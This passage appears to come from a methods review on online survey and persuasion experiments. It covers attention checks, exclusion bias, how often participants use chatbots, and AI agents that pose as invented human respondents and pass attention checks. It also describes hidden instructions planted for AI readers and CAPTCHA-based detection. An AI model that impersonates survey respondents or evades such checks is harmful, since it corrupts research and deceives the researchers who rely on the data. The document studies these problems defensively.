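Apart from the repeat attempts, the team found little evidence that professionals gave worse data. The typical professional finished 7% sooner than the typical non-professional on Lucid and 19% sooner on YouGov. The team found only weak evidence that professionals more often picked the same answer all the way down a grid of questions. Their answers were no less stable when the researchers repeated the questions later. The most relevant result for persuasion studies is that two experimental treatments in the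 Lucid survey affected professionals and other people about equally.

These findings compare professionals with other members of the same panel, so they don't show that the panel as a whole provides good data. If most people on a marketplace are careless, professionals can be no worse than average and still be careless. The records also predate ChatGPT, which professionals can now easily use to save time on open-ended questions.

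*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* found that the worst data on Mechanical Turk came from people who called it their main source of income but spent few hours a week on it. This is another reason not to equate heavy use with bad data. The approval ratings that employers gave workers did not predict data quality, so the audit of ten platforms may have screened out few careless participants by requiring high ratings.

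### Attention checks, writing screeners and speed limits

An attention check usually hides an instruction in an ordinary-looking question. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects American views of China, uses a question that starts by discussing people's tastes in films and ends with an instruction to ignore those tastes and select "Romance" and "Science Fiction". Anyone who picks their favourite genres hasn't read to the end. Pew's question about the space station is instead a trap question, which catches people who say yes whatever they are asked.

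Attention checks misclassify some people, because careless participants can guess right and attentive ones can slip. In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, the researchers used four checks, and between 69% and 81% of participants passed each one. The correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so different people often failed different checks. Requiring participants to pass every check excludes more of the attentive ones. If an attentive person passes any one check 95% of the time, and slips happen independently, that person passes all four only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, so the researcher would exclude about one attentive person in five.

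In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024), Cuskley and Sulik criticise a study that recruited 529 people on Mechanical Turk and declared only 14 of them valid. The study used none of the usual quality filters, counted people who never finished, and treated failed attention checks as signs of a bot. Sulik expects 5 to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

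Nakamura and Imai show how to estimate the share of respondents who are attentive without classifying each one. Three pass-or-fail checks can produce eight patterns of results, and because the shares of these patterns must add up to one, the data provide seven independent numbers. That is enough to solve for the seven unknowns: the share of people who are attentive, the chance that an attentive person passes each check, and the chance that an inattentive person passes each check. The method requires that the checks are informative and that their errors are unrelated among people who are equally attentive. The second condition could easily fail. If two checks both depend on good eyesight or fluent English, attentive people who lack it will tend to fail both.

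They also applied the method to a study that gave people tips for spotting false news and then asked three comprehension questions. Of those who received the tips, 65.6% answered all three correctly at the first attempt, but the method estimates that 83.6% had taken the tips in.

Failing an attention check is weak evidence that someone ignored the treatment. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in several countries about how people want AI regulated, about 61% of respondents passed a demanding check. If the rest had chosen at random, restricting the analysis to those who passed would have made the measured preferences about 1.6 times as strong (1 / 0.61). The preferences became only slightly stronger, so most people who failed must have read well enough to express much the same ones.

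In a writing screener, researchers ask people to write a sentence or two before the study begins and reject answers that are gibberish or off topic. This suits studies where participants have to type to an AI. Pew tested a commercial screening service that combines a writing question with other checks, but didn't turn anyone away. Nearly half of the respondents failed, and 70% of those had given an unacceptable written answer. A writing screener also keeps out honest people who dislike typing or write English badly, and these people may respond differently to a chatbot.

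Researchers can drop people who finish too fast, or stop everyone from leaving a page before a set time, but neither method does much to identify people who aren't reading. Mercer says that checks for speeding and for giving the same answer throughout miss most bogus respondents. Professional respondents are fast, but their answers are about as good as other people's, so dropping fast respondents may remove usable data. When a page is locked, participants can look at something else until the time is up.

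### Dropping people after the treatment

The timing of an attention check matters as much as its accuracy. If the check comes before random assignment, the treatment cannot affect who fails. The researcher can then drop those who fail and still have comparable groups, although the result applies only to people who pass. If the check comes after assignment, the treatment can affect who fails, so dropping those people can make the groups no longer comparable.

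Suppose a conversation with an AI has no effect on anyone's opinion. Half of the participants are patient and rate a policy at 60 on average, and the other half are impatient and rate it at 40. The treatment and control groups have the same mix of people, so both average 50. The treatment group has a long conversation, after which the impatient people fail an attention check. The control group reads one paragraph, and everyone passes. When the researcher drops those who failed, only patient people remain in the treatment group, and its average rises to 60. The control group still averages 50, so the researcher finds a persuasive effect of 10 points when the true effect is zero.

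Dropping participants who fail a manipulation check, which tests whether they took in the treatment, can leave groups that no longer match, even when the failure rates are similar. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) repeated an experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. The check asked how much more effective the nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one. In two of the versions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other. Dropping them would have removed different sorts of people from the two groups.

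Such a check can also measure what people believed beforehand. In another experiment, participants read an invented news story about either an economic decline or a boom, then were asked which it had described. Their answers reflected what they already thought of the economy. Dropping participants who answered wrongly would leave more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the boom group, so the story would seem to have changed opinions even if it had no effect. The same problem could arise in a persuasion experiment that asks participants what the AI argued.

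In AI experiments, the safe analysis compares everyone assigned to the treatment, including people who barely talked to the chatbot, with everyone assigned to the control condition. A researcher who drops those people cannot drop their counterparts in the control group, because that group had no chatbot and the researcher cannot tell which of its members would have barely talked. Comparing everyone gives the diluted effect, which is 8 points in the first example.

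If the treatment has no effect on people who ignore it, dividing the measured effect by the share of participants who paid attention gives the effect on attentive participants. If the measured effect is 8 points and 80% of participants paid attention, the effect on those participants is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. If an overly strict attention check passes only 60% of participants, the same calculation gives 8 / 0.6 = 13.3 points, which is too high.

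### What strict screening does to the sample

Screening before the treatment avoids this bias, but it changes who is left in the sample. Mercer compared three ways of cleaning the Pew sample: dropping people who failed any of four trap questions, using the commercial screening service, and keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file. The order effect in the table is the average number of percentage points an answer gains from appearing first in the list, which should be about zero if people are reading.

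| Screening method | Share removed | Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Order effect | 2024 presidential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 | Harris ahead by 3 |
| Screening service | 48% | 2% | 4 | Harris ahead by 6 |
| Voter file match | 64% | 12% | 9 | Harris ahead by 7 |

Matching respondents to the voter file made the answers worse, because many careful people declined to give their names and addresses. Trap questions removed the fewest people and improved the answers the most.

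All three methods moved the sample's reported vote toward Harris, and so further from the actual result, since Trump won. Careless respondents had disproportionately said they voted for Trump, perhaps because many just named the winner. Their answers had hidden a surplus of Harris supporters among the careful respondents, which screening exposed and demographic weighting did not correct.

The trap questions were 22 percentage points more likely to flag people who said they were Hispanic than non-Hispanic white respondents. Mercer thinks that many of these people were not Hispanic, and said they were because it helps them qualify for surveys or because they say yes to everything. If so, removing them makes the sample more accurate, even though it appears to reduce the number of Hispanic respondents. The screening service was also 13 percentage points more likely to flag people with no more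 than a high school education than it was to flag college graduates. Some of those people were probably careless and others struggled with the questions, and the researcher cannot tell how many of each there were. Opt-in panels already have too few people without degrees, so a strict screen may remove some of the participants who are hardest to replace.

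## How often participants answer with AI

Attention checks do little to catch participants who give the question to a chatbot, because the chatbot reads all of it. Arguments about how common this is often conflate three behaviours, which Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Reply to Westwood*. In AI assistance, a person takes the study but uses a chatbot for help with some answers. In delegation, a person with a genuine account opens a survey and lets an AI agent fill it in. In infiltration, AI agents hold panel accounts under false identities and complete studies with no human taking part.

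The damage to a study depends on how much of it is answered with AI. Someone who used a chatbot for one answer may still have read the message or argued with the persuader, so their other answers have some value. When a panel member has a chatbot complete the whole survey, no person receives the treatment. An operator with many fake accounts could fill dozens of places in the same study with answers biased in the same direction.

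*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, called spillover, which can occur even when participants don't answer with AI. For example, a participant in a bargaining game may suspect that the other player is a chatbot and cooperate less. No detector would flag the participant's choices, because a human made them, but they are not the choices the researcher wanted to observe. Nobody has a good estimate of how common spillover is.

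### What an AI agent can do

The best-known evidence on capability comes from Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood tested an agent that ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each trial, the agent received an invented identity, including an age, an income and a political party, and answered as that person. Across 300 identities with 20 attention checks each, it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. The paper's larger total of 43,800 counts answers to all its questions, most of which were not attention checks. The agent also never claimed to have visited the moon or to have been elected president, so trap questions that catch careless people would not have caught it.

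An agent like this could also distort an experiment. Westwood had it take part in a known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. In an earlier study with human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy, a treatment effect of 9 points. The agent's answers gave 57% and 23%, an effect of 34 points. Asked what the study was about, the agent guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers fitted that hypothesis better than people's answers did. If agents supplied 5% of the responses, the measured effect would be

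0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 34 = 10.25 points

instead of 9. Inattentive people usually shrink an effect, so a researcher who expects bad data to make results weaker could be misled. The distortion varies by topic, however. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

These tests show that software can give answers that pass the usual checks. That conclusion is safer now than when Westwood reached it, because models have improved a lot since o4-mini. The tests don't show that agents are taking surveys. For most of them, Westwood sent questions directly to the model instead of using the slower software that fills in a web page. The agent never joined a panel, built up an account history or waited for an invitation.

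Westwood's work is therefore much better evidence that panel members could delegate their answers to AI than that AI agents could infiltrate a panel. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists what an agent would need to join its panel, including a phone number from a major US carrier, personal details that match public records, and answers that stay consistent from one survey to the next. Verasight sells access to the panel and so has an interest in describing it as secure, but Westwood's tests did not include requirements like these. Such requirements do less to prevent delegation, because real members can pass the identity checks themselves and then have an agent answer the surveys.

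In the paper, Westwood does not claim that agents dominate survey panels and warns that researchers will probably be unable to measure the problem exactly. Westwood goes further in public statements, saying in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." One calculation behind the alarm uses seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate led. But the race was almost tied, so a few dozen responses of any kind could have changed the leader. The calculation also assumes that the fake respondents had already got into the polls.

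Cost is another obstacle, although Westwood estimates that the agent can complete a typical survey for about 5 cents, against a payment of perhaps $1.50. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, researchers asked outside experts to build agents that could pass a survey containing 12 AI detection tests. All six agents whose builders did not know the tests failed. The researchers never caught the agent whose builder knew every test and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

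At that price, nobody would use such an agent to earn money from surveys, but someone who wanted to sway a poll might still pay it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) also point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the cost of running AI agents has been falling fast, so this protection may not last.

### What participants report and what researchers infer

The simplest way to find out how many participants use AI is to ask them. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported the result as a third of online survey takers, and it became one of the most quoted figures on the subject. The figure counts everyone who had ever used AI this way, whether once or daily, so it does not mean that AI wrote a third of the answers.

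In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific members whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Only 11.3% said yes. People may hide this for fear of losing their accounts, so the team gave another 1,996 members a list experiment. Each participant in a list experiment sees several statements and reports how many are true of them, without revealing which ones. The statement about using AI appears on some participants' lists but not others. If the average count is 1.10 without that statement and 1.24 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it as true.

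The list experiment put AI use at 14.2%, with an uncertainty range of 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference between this estimate and the rate people reported when asked directly could easily be due to chance, so the survey gives no clear evidence that people lied about using AI. The drop from 34.3% in 2024 doesn't show that AI use fell, because the questions and samples differed.

Researchers have also inferred AI use from the answers themselves or from how participants entered them. Rilla and colleagues cite a crowdwork experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. The task was to summarise scientific text, which is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The result is reasonable evidence about paid writing tasks but little evidence about surveys made up of rating scales.

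Rilla and colleagues also ran a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers were clearly written by AI, such as one in which the respondent claimed not to experience confusion "in the same way humans do". The 2025 preprint described "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, but the published version calls the copying and pasting a sign of potential cases. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because people also copy a question to translate it or paste in an answer they drafted elsewhere.

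Researchers who infer AI use can also mistake one kind for another. CloudResearch, a company that runs survey panels, describes a researcher who hid an instruction for AI systems in a survey and concluded that the participants who followed it were bots. Some had followed only the parts that made sense, and CloudResearch concludes that these were people using a chatbot selectively. That is plausible, although a capable AI agent might also ignore an instruction that looked out of place.

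### Chat histories matched with submissions

Sehgal and colleagues examined what people had asked ChatGPT instead of relying on self-reports or detectors. An unrelated study in winter 2026 had collected chat histories donated by 767 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Sehgal's team later invited them to upload Prolific's record of the studies they had taken. Of the 425 who did, 408 had usable records.

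Prolific's record shows when each submission began and ended, and the chat history shows when the person sent each message. If someone had written to ChatGPT during a submission, an AI model assessed whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the participant was asked to provide. Such help counted even if the study allowed it, but help with the wording of an answer the participant had already given did not.

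The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. People sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 submissions (1.76%), and the AI model classified 7,100 (1.00%, with a margin of error from 0.72% to 1.32%) as AI-assisted. The lead author labelled 100 of those 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. The disagreements matter little for the main result, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if every conversation had been about the study.

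Yet 68.4% of the same people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because each person made about 1,750 submissions on average. Someone who uses ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰).

These figures also suggest that people underreport their AI use. In a follow-up to the 2026 survey, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, then at least 43% of all members had (0.63 × 0.684), about three times the share in the list experiment. Some of the gap may come from people who forgot a single use years earlier or did not think of it as help. The donors may also have had longer histories on Prolific, and so more chances to use ChatGPT on a study.

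A few people accounted for most of the assistance. The top 5%, 21 people, produced 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 217 each. Without them, the overall rate of assistance falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. The published percentages imply that these 21 people made about 12% of all submissions and used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their own.

People tended to use ChatGPT briefly within a submission. 40% of assisted submissions had only one exchange. In the rest, the time between the first and last message typically covered 29% of the study. This looks like people getting help with particular questions rather than delegating whole studies, though these histories would not show the use of an agent from another company.

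Participants used AI even for subjective and fixed-format questions. Of the assisted submissions, 55.1% included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference, and 52.6% included help with a fixed-format answer, such as a rating or a multiple-choice option. The outcome in a persuasion experiment is usually a rating of this kind.

Researchers almost always paid participants who used ChatGPT. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the participant's conversation with ChatGPT showed that the study had banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. They may not have noticed the AI use, or may not have thought a rejection was worth a dispute. Approval therefore doesn't indicate whether a participant used AI.

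### How far the 1% figure carries

The donors were volunteers, and volunteers may be more honest than other people. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, 767 completed it and donated their histories. Those who used ChatGPT heavily on paid studies had a reason not to donate. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who later uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as donors who didn't, but this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to donate a chat history. The donors handed over their histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, which somewhat reduces the concern about who volunteered, though they could still have deleted embarrassing conversations.

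The data also leave out other chatbots, and 76.5% of the donors used at least one of these more than once a month. If donors used them on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the true rate would be about 2%. To reach 10%, donors would have to get nine times as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, which is hard to believe of people who use ChatGPT every week. Studying only weekly users also makes the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. If the 37% of members who use ChatGPT less often never used AI on studies, the rate for all of Prolific would be closer to 0.6%.

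The result covers one direct panel with comparatively strict checks, so it can't be assumed to hold for marketplaces. The rate showed no upward trend in more than three years, even as chatbots improved enormously, which is a reason to doubt predictions of a sudden surge in AI answers. But the records end in February 2026, when tools that can operate a browser unaided had only recently become widely available.

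The largest difficulty in applying the 1% figure to AI experiments is that it averages over many kinds of study. Participants used AI more often in studies that took longer and paid more. An hour-long argument with a chatbot is long and well paid by Prolific's standards, so the rate of AI use there is probably above 1%, and for a long writing task it could be far above 1%.

An average of 1% AI answers would do little harm to most experiments. Suppose participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and 1% of the ratings in each group come from a chatbot. Even if the chatbot always answered 100 in the treatment group and 0 in the control group, it would add at most one point to the measured effect. That cannot explain an 8-point persuasive effect, but it could outweigh a half-point difference between two AI models.

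Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% of participants used AI, which reduced an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36 (0.9 × 0.40). Inattentive participants dilute effects in the same way. If 1% used AI, the effect would fall only to 0.396.

### Searching for agents on survey platforms

Researchers can learn little about delegation or infiltration from chat histories, so they look for agents with tests inside the survey. Prolific's 13-sample audit flagged at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk, but outsiders could not inspect its main tool. The tests and data for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* are public. The researchers also gave the same survey to 211 people in person, a comparison most such work lacks, to learn how often people fail tests meant to detect machines.

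Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. The researchers kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of these people failed and that caught many AI agents, and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible agent. That included 2.4% of the people tested in person. Online, the rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect panel, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

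Tchernichovski and Jacoby treat these percentages as the share of AI bots on each platform, but the data don't support that. People at home can look up answers or paste in text, and may fail a test for that reason, whereas the people tested in person had a research assistant nearby. The 6.0% on Prolific is only 12 of 200 people, so the difference from the in-person group could be chance. The Mechanical Turk result does show a serious problem, whether the cause was agents, simpler bots or people breaking the rules.

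CloudResearch has reported AI agents that it considers fully autonomous. In the company's undated post *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson says they make up less than 0.1% of traffic on its platforms. Most were crude and easy to catch, and a handful were sophisticated and expensive to run. Robinson had previously written that CloudResearch had not yet seen any fully autonomous agents.

This is the most direct claim that agents are now being used on real panels and not only in demonstrations, but it is hard to evaluate. CloudResearch understandably keeps its detection methods secret, because publishing them would help people who build agents. It sells panel access and fraud detection, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as real but under control. The figure covers only the agents that CloudResearch caught, and it counts attempts to complete a survey, some of which may never have reached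 a researcher. The post also does not make clear whether genuine members or people using false identities set up the agents.

AI-generated responses are a much bigger problem outside panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers advertised through social media and professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. An open link has no accounts, identity checks or limits on repeat entries, so one person with a script can submit thousands of responses. Such cases are very weak evidence about how often Prolific participants use AI, but they are relevant to anyone who plans to recruit for an AI experiment by posting a link.

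### The dispute of 2026

Westwood's paper set off a debate whose contributors often argued about different things. In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues claimed in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might already be completing reaction-time experiments. They had tested 39 Prolific members on a task that measures how fast people respond to a target after a cue. Human reaction times usually include some very slow responses, and successive times tend to be similar, but several participants' times looked more like numbers drawn at random from a bell curve.

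Few of the suspected bots showed all the warning signs. Van der Stigchel and colleagues took this to mean that some bots were more sophisticated than others. But we would expect the same pattern if there were no bots and the signs reflected ordinary differences between people.

In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for a single experiment would cost more than it could earn. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team accepted that its markers could not establish that bots were present. It kept the general warning and supported it with videos of bots performing three typical tasks from written prompts alone. The videos weaken the argument about cost, since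 writing a prompt is cheap. But they are evidence only of what bots can do, and the original claim that bots had entered a particular dataset no longer has support.

Westwood also co-wrote a reply to Van der Stigchel's letter with Samuel Frederick, and they described AI contamination as "real and substantial" in its title. They audited one platform and identified AI use from typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues object that nothing indicates Westwood and Frederick first took the usual steps to discourage AI use, so a typical researcher would probably see a lower rate. They also complain that the reply did not include the questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, so nobody can check the result.

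Their central objection, which is fair, is that Westwood's work treats assistance, delegation and infiltration as one threat. Pasted text can show that somebody used a chatbot, but it is no evidence that agents have entered panels under false names, and an agent that passes attention checks is no evidence that people are pasting. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is overstated. The October 2025 manuscript offers the code that generates the agent's answers and withholds only the scripts that submit them to a survey. Outsiders can therefore check the pass rates, but not how well the agent performs on a live survey page.

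Rothschild and colleagues declare that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. The other three authors come from two universities and the research organisation NORC. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper and both February letters, rejected the reply in May, and the authors posted it online unchanged. Neither the rejection nor the ties to Prolific make the distinction wrong or less useful. The ties are a better reason for caution about the reply's assurances that panels such as Prolific can spot agents, because those assurances rest on safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

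### Why the estimates differ

Most of the published figures can be true together, because they measure different things.

| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, 2024 | Prolific members who had used AI on open-ended questions | 34.3% |
| List experiment, 2026 | Prolific members who had used AI on any Prolific study | 14.2% |
| Donated chat histories | Weekly ChatGPT users who had used it on at least one study | 68.4% |
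| Donated chat histories | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1.0% |
| Rilla and colleagues' pilot | Participants who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
| Tests on seven platforms | Participants who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% to 41% |
| CloudResearch's monitoring | Traffic from agents judged fully autonomous | Under 0.1% |

Estimates differ most depending on whether they count the people who have used AI or the submissions affected by it. A researcher who reads that a third of panel members have used AI may throw out good data, or give up on online studies, when perhaps one in a hundred responses is affected. The task matters almost as much. Researchers who study AI use tend to choose tasks that invite it, such as summarising text, so the rates they find are too high for research in general. Those rates may be about right for another study that asks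 people to write summaries.

Errors in the tests matter most when AI use is rare. Suppose that 1% of participants use AI, and that a test catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of honest people. About 3.4% of participants then fail, more than three times the true rate of AI use, and seven in ten of those who fail are honest. Missed cases make the estimate too low, and nobody knows by how much for AI agents, because an agent that passes every test looks the same in the data as a person.

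The evidence on AI assistance is fairly strong for one panel, where it affected about 1% of ordinary submissions up to early 2026. The evidence on AI agents is weaker, consisting of demonstrations, failed tests with several possible causes, and one company's account of what it caught. The most useful number for a persuasion experiment is the rate in that experiment, given its length, pay and amount of writing, so the researcher has to measure it there.

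## Detecting and preventing AI-assisted answers

The harm that AI-assisted answers do to an experiment depends on how common they are and on what effect they show. If s is their share of the sample, the weighted sum for the measured effect becomes

measured effect = (1 − s) × effect on people + s × effect in AI-written answers

Suppose a message moves people by 10 points. If AI-written answers show no effect, the estimate falls to 9.9 when they make up 1% of the sample and to 7 when they make up 30%. If they show an effect of 20 points, the estimate rises to 10.1 at 1% and to 13 at 30%. A researcher who measures 10 points in a sample with 30% AI-written answers therefore can't tell whether the effect on people is 14.3 points or 5.7.

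The direction of the error is hard to predict, especially when the treatment is a conversation. A participant can paste the persuader's messages into a second chatbot and paste its replies back, reading little of either. If the participant then gives their own rating, it will probably show almost no effect. If the second chatbot chooses the rating, a good argument may shift it more than it would shift a person's, or the rating may stay at the opinion the participant first gave the chatbot. The chatbot may also infer what the researcher hopes to find, as Westwood's agent did.

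The error can be larger if the two groups contain different shares of AI-written answers. The shares may differ when the control group has no conversation, because its members have less reason to seek help. Suppose people average 50 in the control group and 60 in the treatment group, and 30% of the treatment group let a chatbot choose their rating. If the chatbot always answers 80, the treatment average becomes 66 and the measured effect is 16 points instead of 10. If it always answers 40, the measured effect is 4.

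### Five versions of one survey

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin tested some countermeasures in July and August 2025. They gave a survey about drones and privacy to 250 people in the United States, all with approval rates above 98%.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
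| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes, with pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

In the first four versions, the researchers suspected participants of using AI if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted to using AI. The gap in suspected AI use between Mechanical Turk and Prolific is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together.

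The request not to use AI reduced the number of suspects from four to none. A difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten, and the request could not have done better, because there were only four people to deter. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an older, larger and more informative experiment, in which 720 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when workers were told directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the text. Asking people to use their own words, without mentioning AI, had no clear effect. The data date from 2023, and chatbots now read images easily, so the image probably deters fewer people today.

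In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants used ChatGPT less when they expected a human to assess their writing. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics experiments, will randomly vary pay, prevention tools and penalties for AI use among about 3,000 Prolific participants. It should be able to detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two groups of 50.

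A request had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts and the version with the request in none. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 without the request and 7 with it. When the survey asked about AI use, the agents nearly always disclosed it. These were ordinary consumer products, and someone who builds an agent to earn money from surveys can design it not to refuse or disclose AI use.

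Detected AI use on Mechanical Turk fell from 83.7% to 27.5% when pasting was blocked. This drop exaggerates the benefit, because pasting was the main sign of AI use and the block removed it. Some answers still read like a chatbot's. Nearly three in ten participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, and another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the script that recorded it. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to keep allowing pasting, but their advice is based on one unusually bad platform, and studies that compare expert human persuaders with AI have blocked pasting.

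All these percentages are for suspected AI use, because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. They devised their rule after reading the responses and logs, so its agreement with their suspicions is weak evidence that it works. They had tried to get such a record from 88 student volunteers by telling some of them to use AI, but the students did not behave like people at home. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey.

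Self-reports cannot make up for the limits of other detection methods. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using AI, including the five the rule flagged. In the summarising experiment, 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

### Logs, traps and CAPTCHAs

Rilla and colleagues added several safeguards after a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on one page. That figure is best read as an upper limit on AI use through copying and pasting, because it includes people who copied or pasted for other reasons. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of responses involved copying or pasting, but only 23% met the stricter rule for AI use, even counting people who admitted to using AI. Total AI use in the pilot could be higher than 45%, since participants can photograph the screen and retype a chatbot's answer.

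The main study had about 1,000 participants, and each safeguard caught few of them:

| Safeguard | What counted as a warning sign | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA with a box to tick, used twice | Failing to get through | 0.2% |
| Invisible CAPTCHA that scores behaviour from 0 to 1 | A score below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Instruction in white text on a white background | Including the word "hazelnut" | 1.6% |
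| Blocked copying and pasting | Trying to copy or paste | 4.7% |

The four safeguards together caught at most about 9% of participants, a figure that assumes nobody triggered more than one. Rilla and colleagues still found identical nonsensical answers from a few people who had passed every safeguard. Of the 16 participants who wrote "hazelnut", only two had low scores on the CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. One explanation is that the CAPTCHA and the hidden text detect different behaviour, since a person can solve a CAPTCHA and then paste the whole page, including that text, into a chatbot.

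We can't tell from these results how much AI use the safeguards prevented. Rilla and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration. They did not randomly assign people to versions with and without safeguards, and nobody knows how many of the people caught had used AI. Hidden text can also catch honest people. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, it may become visible in a browser's dark mode or to someone who uses assistive technology.

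Keystroke records give more direct evidence. If an answer contains 400 characters and the participant pressed 30 keys, the participant did not type it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* applied this test to 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter it. The text could have come from a chatbot or from another person. In simulations, that much outsourcing shrank effects by 10% and raised the required sample by up to 30%. Most of that increase follows from the smaller effects alone, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size (1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23).

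Simple open-ended questions also help detect AI use, at least for now. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and many of them chose a relative or friend. Anyone who tells a chatbot to answer like an ordinary person can defeat this test.

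Completion time is a poor guide to whether a participant used AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the typical suspected AI user took 607 seconds to finish, compared with 372 for other participants, though the difference could be due to chance. In the summarising experiment, people who admitted to using AI finished about 22% sooner. A chatbot saves time on a long summary, but probably not on a short answer that is quicker to type than to request.

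### Prolific's checks and its guarantee

Prolific offers researchers two "authenticity checks". One looks for chatbot use in free-text answers, based on about 15 behaviours such as pasting and switching tabs. The other looks for AI agents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that 98.7% of the submissions flagged by the first check involved AI, and that the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine submissions.

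The 98.7% figure cannot hold for an ordinary Prolific study. Both figures can be true only if at least 31% of the submissions in Prolific's test involved AI. If only 1% of a study's participants use AI, as the donated chat histories suggest, more than a third of the people the check flags will not have used it, even if the check catches everyone who did.

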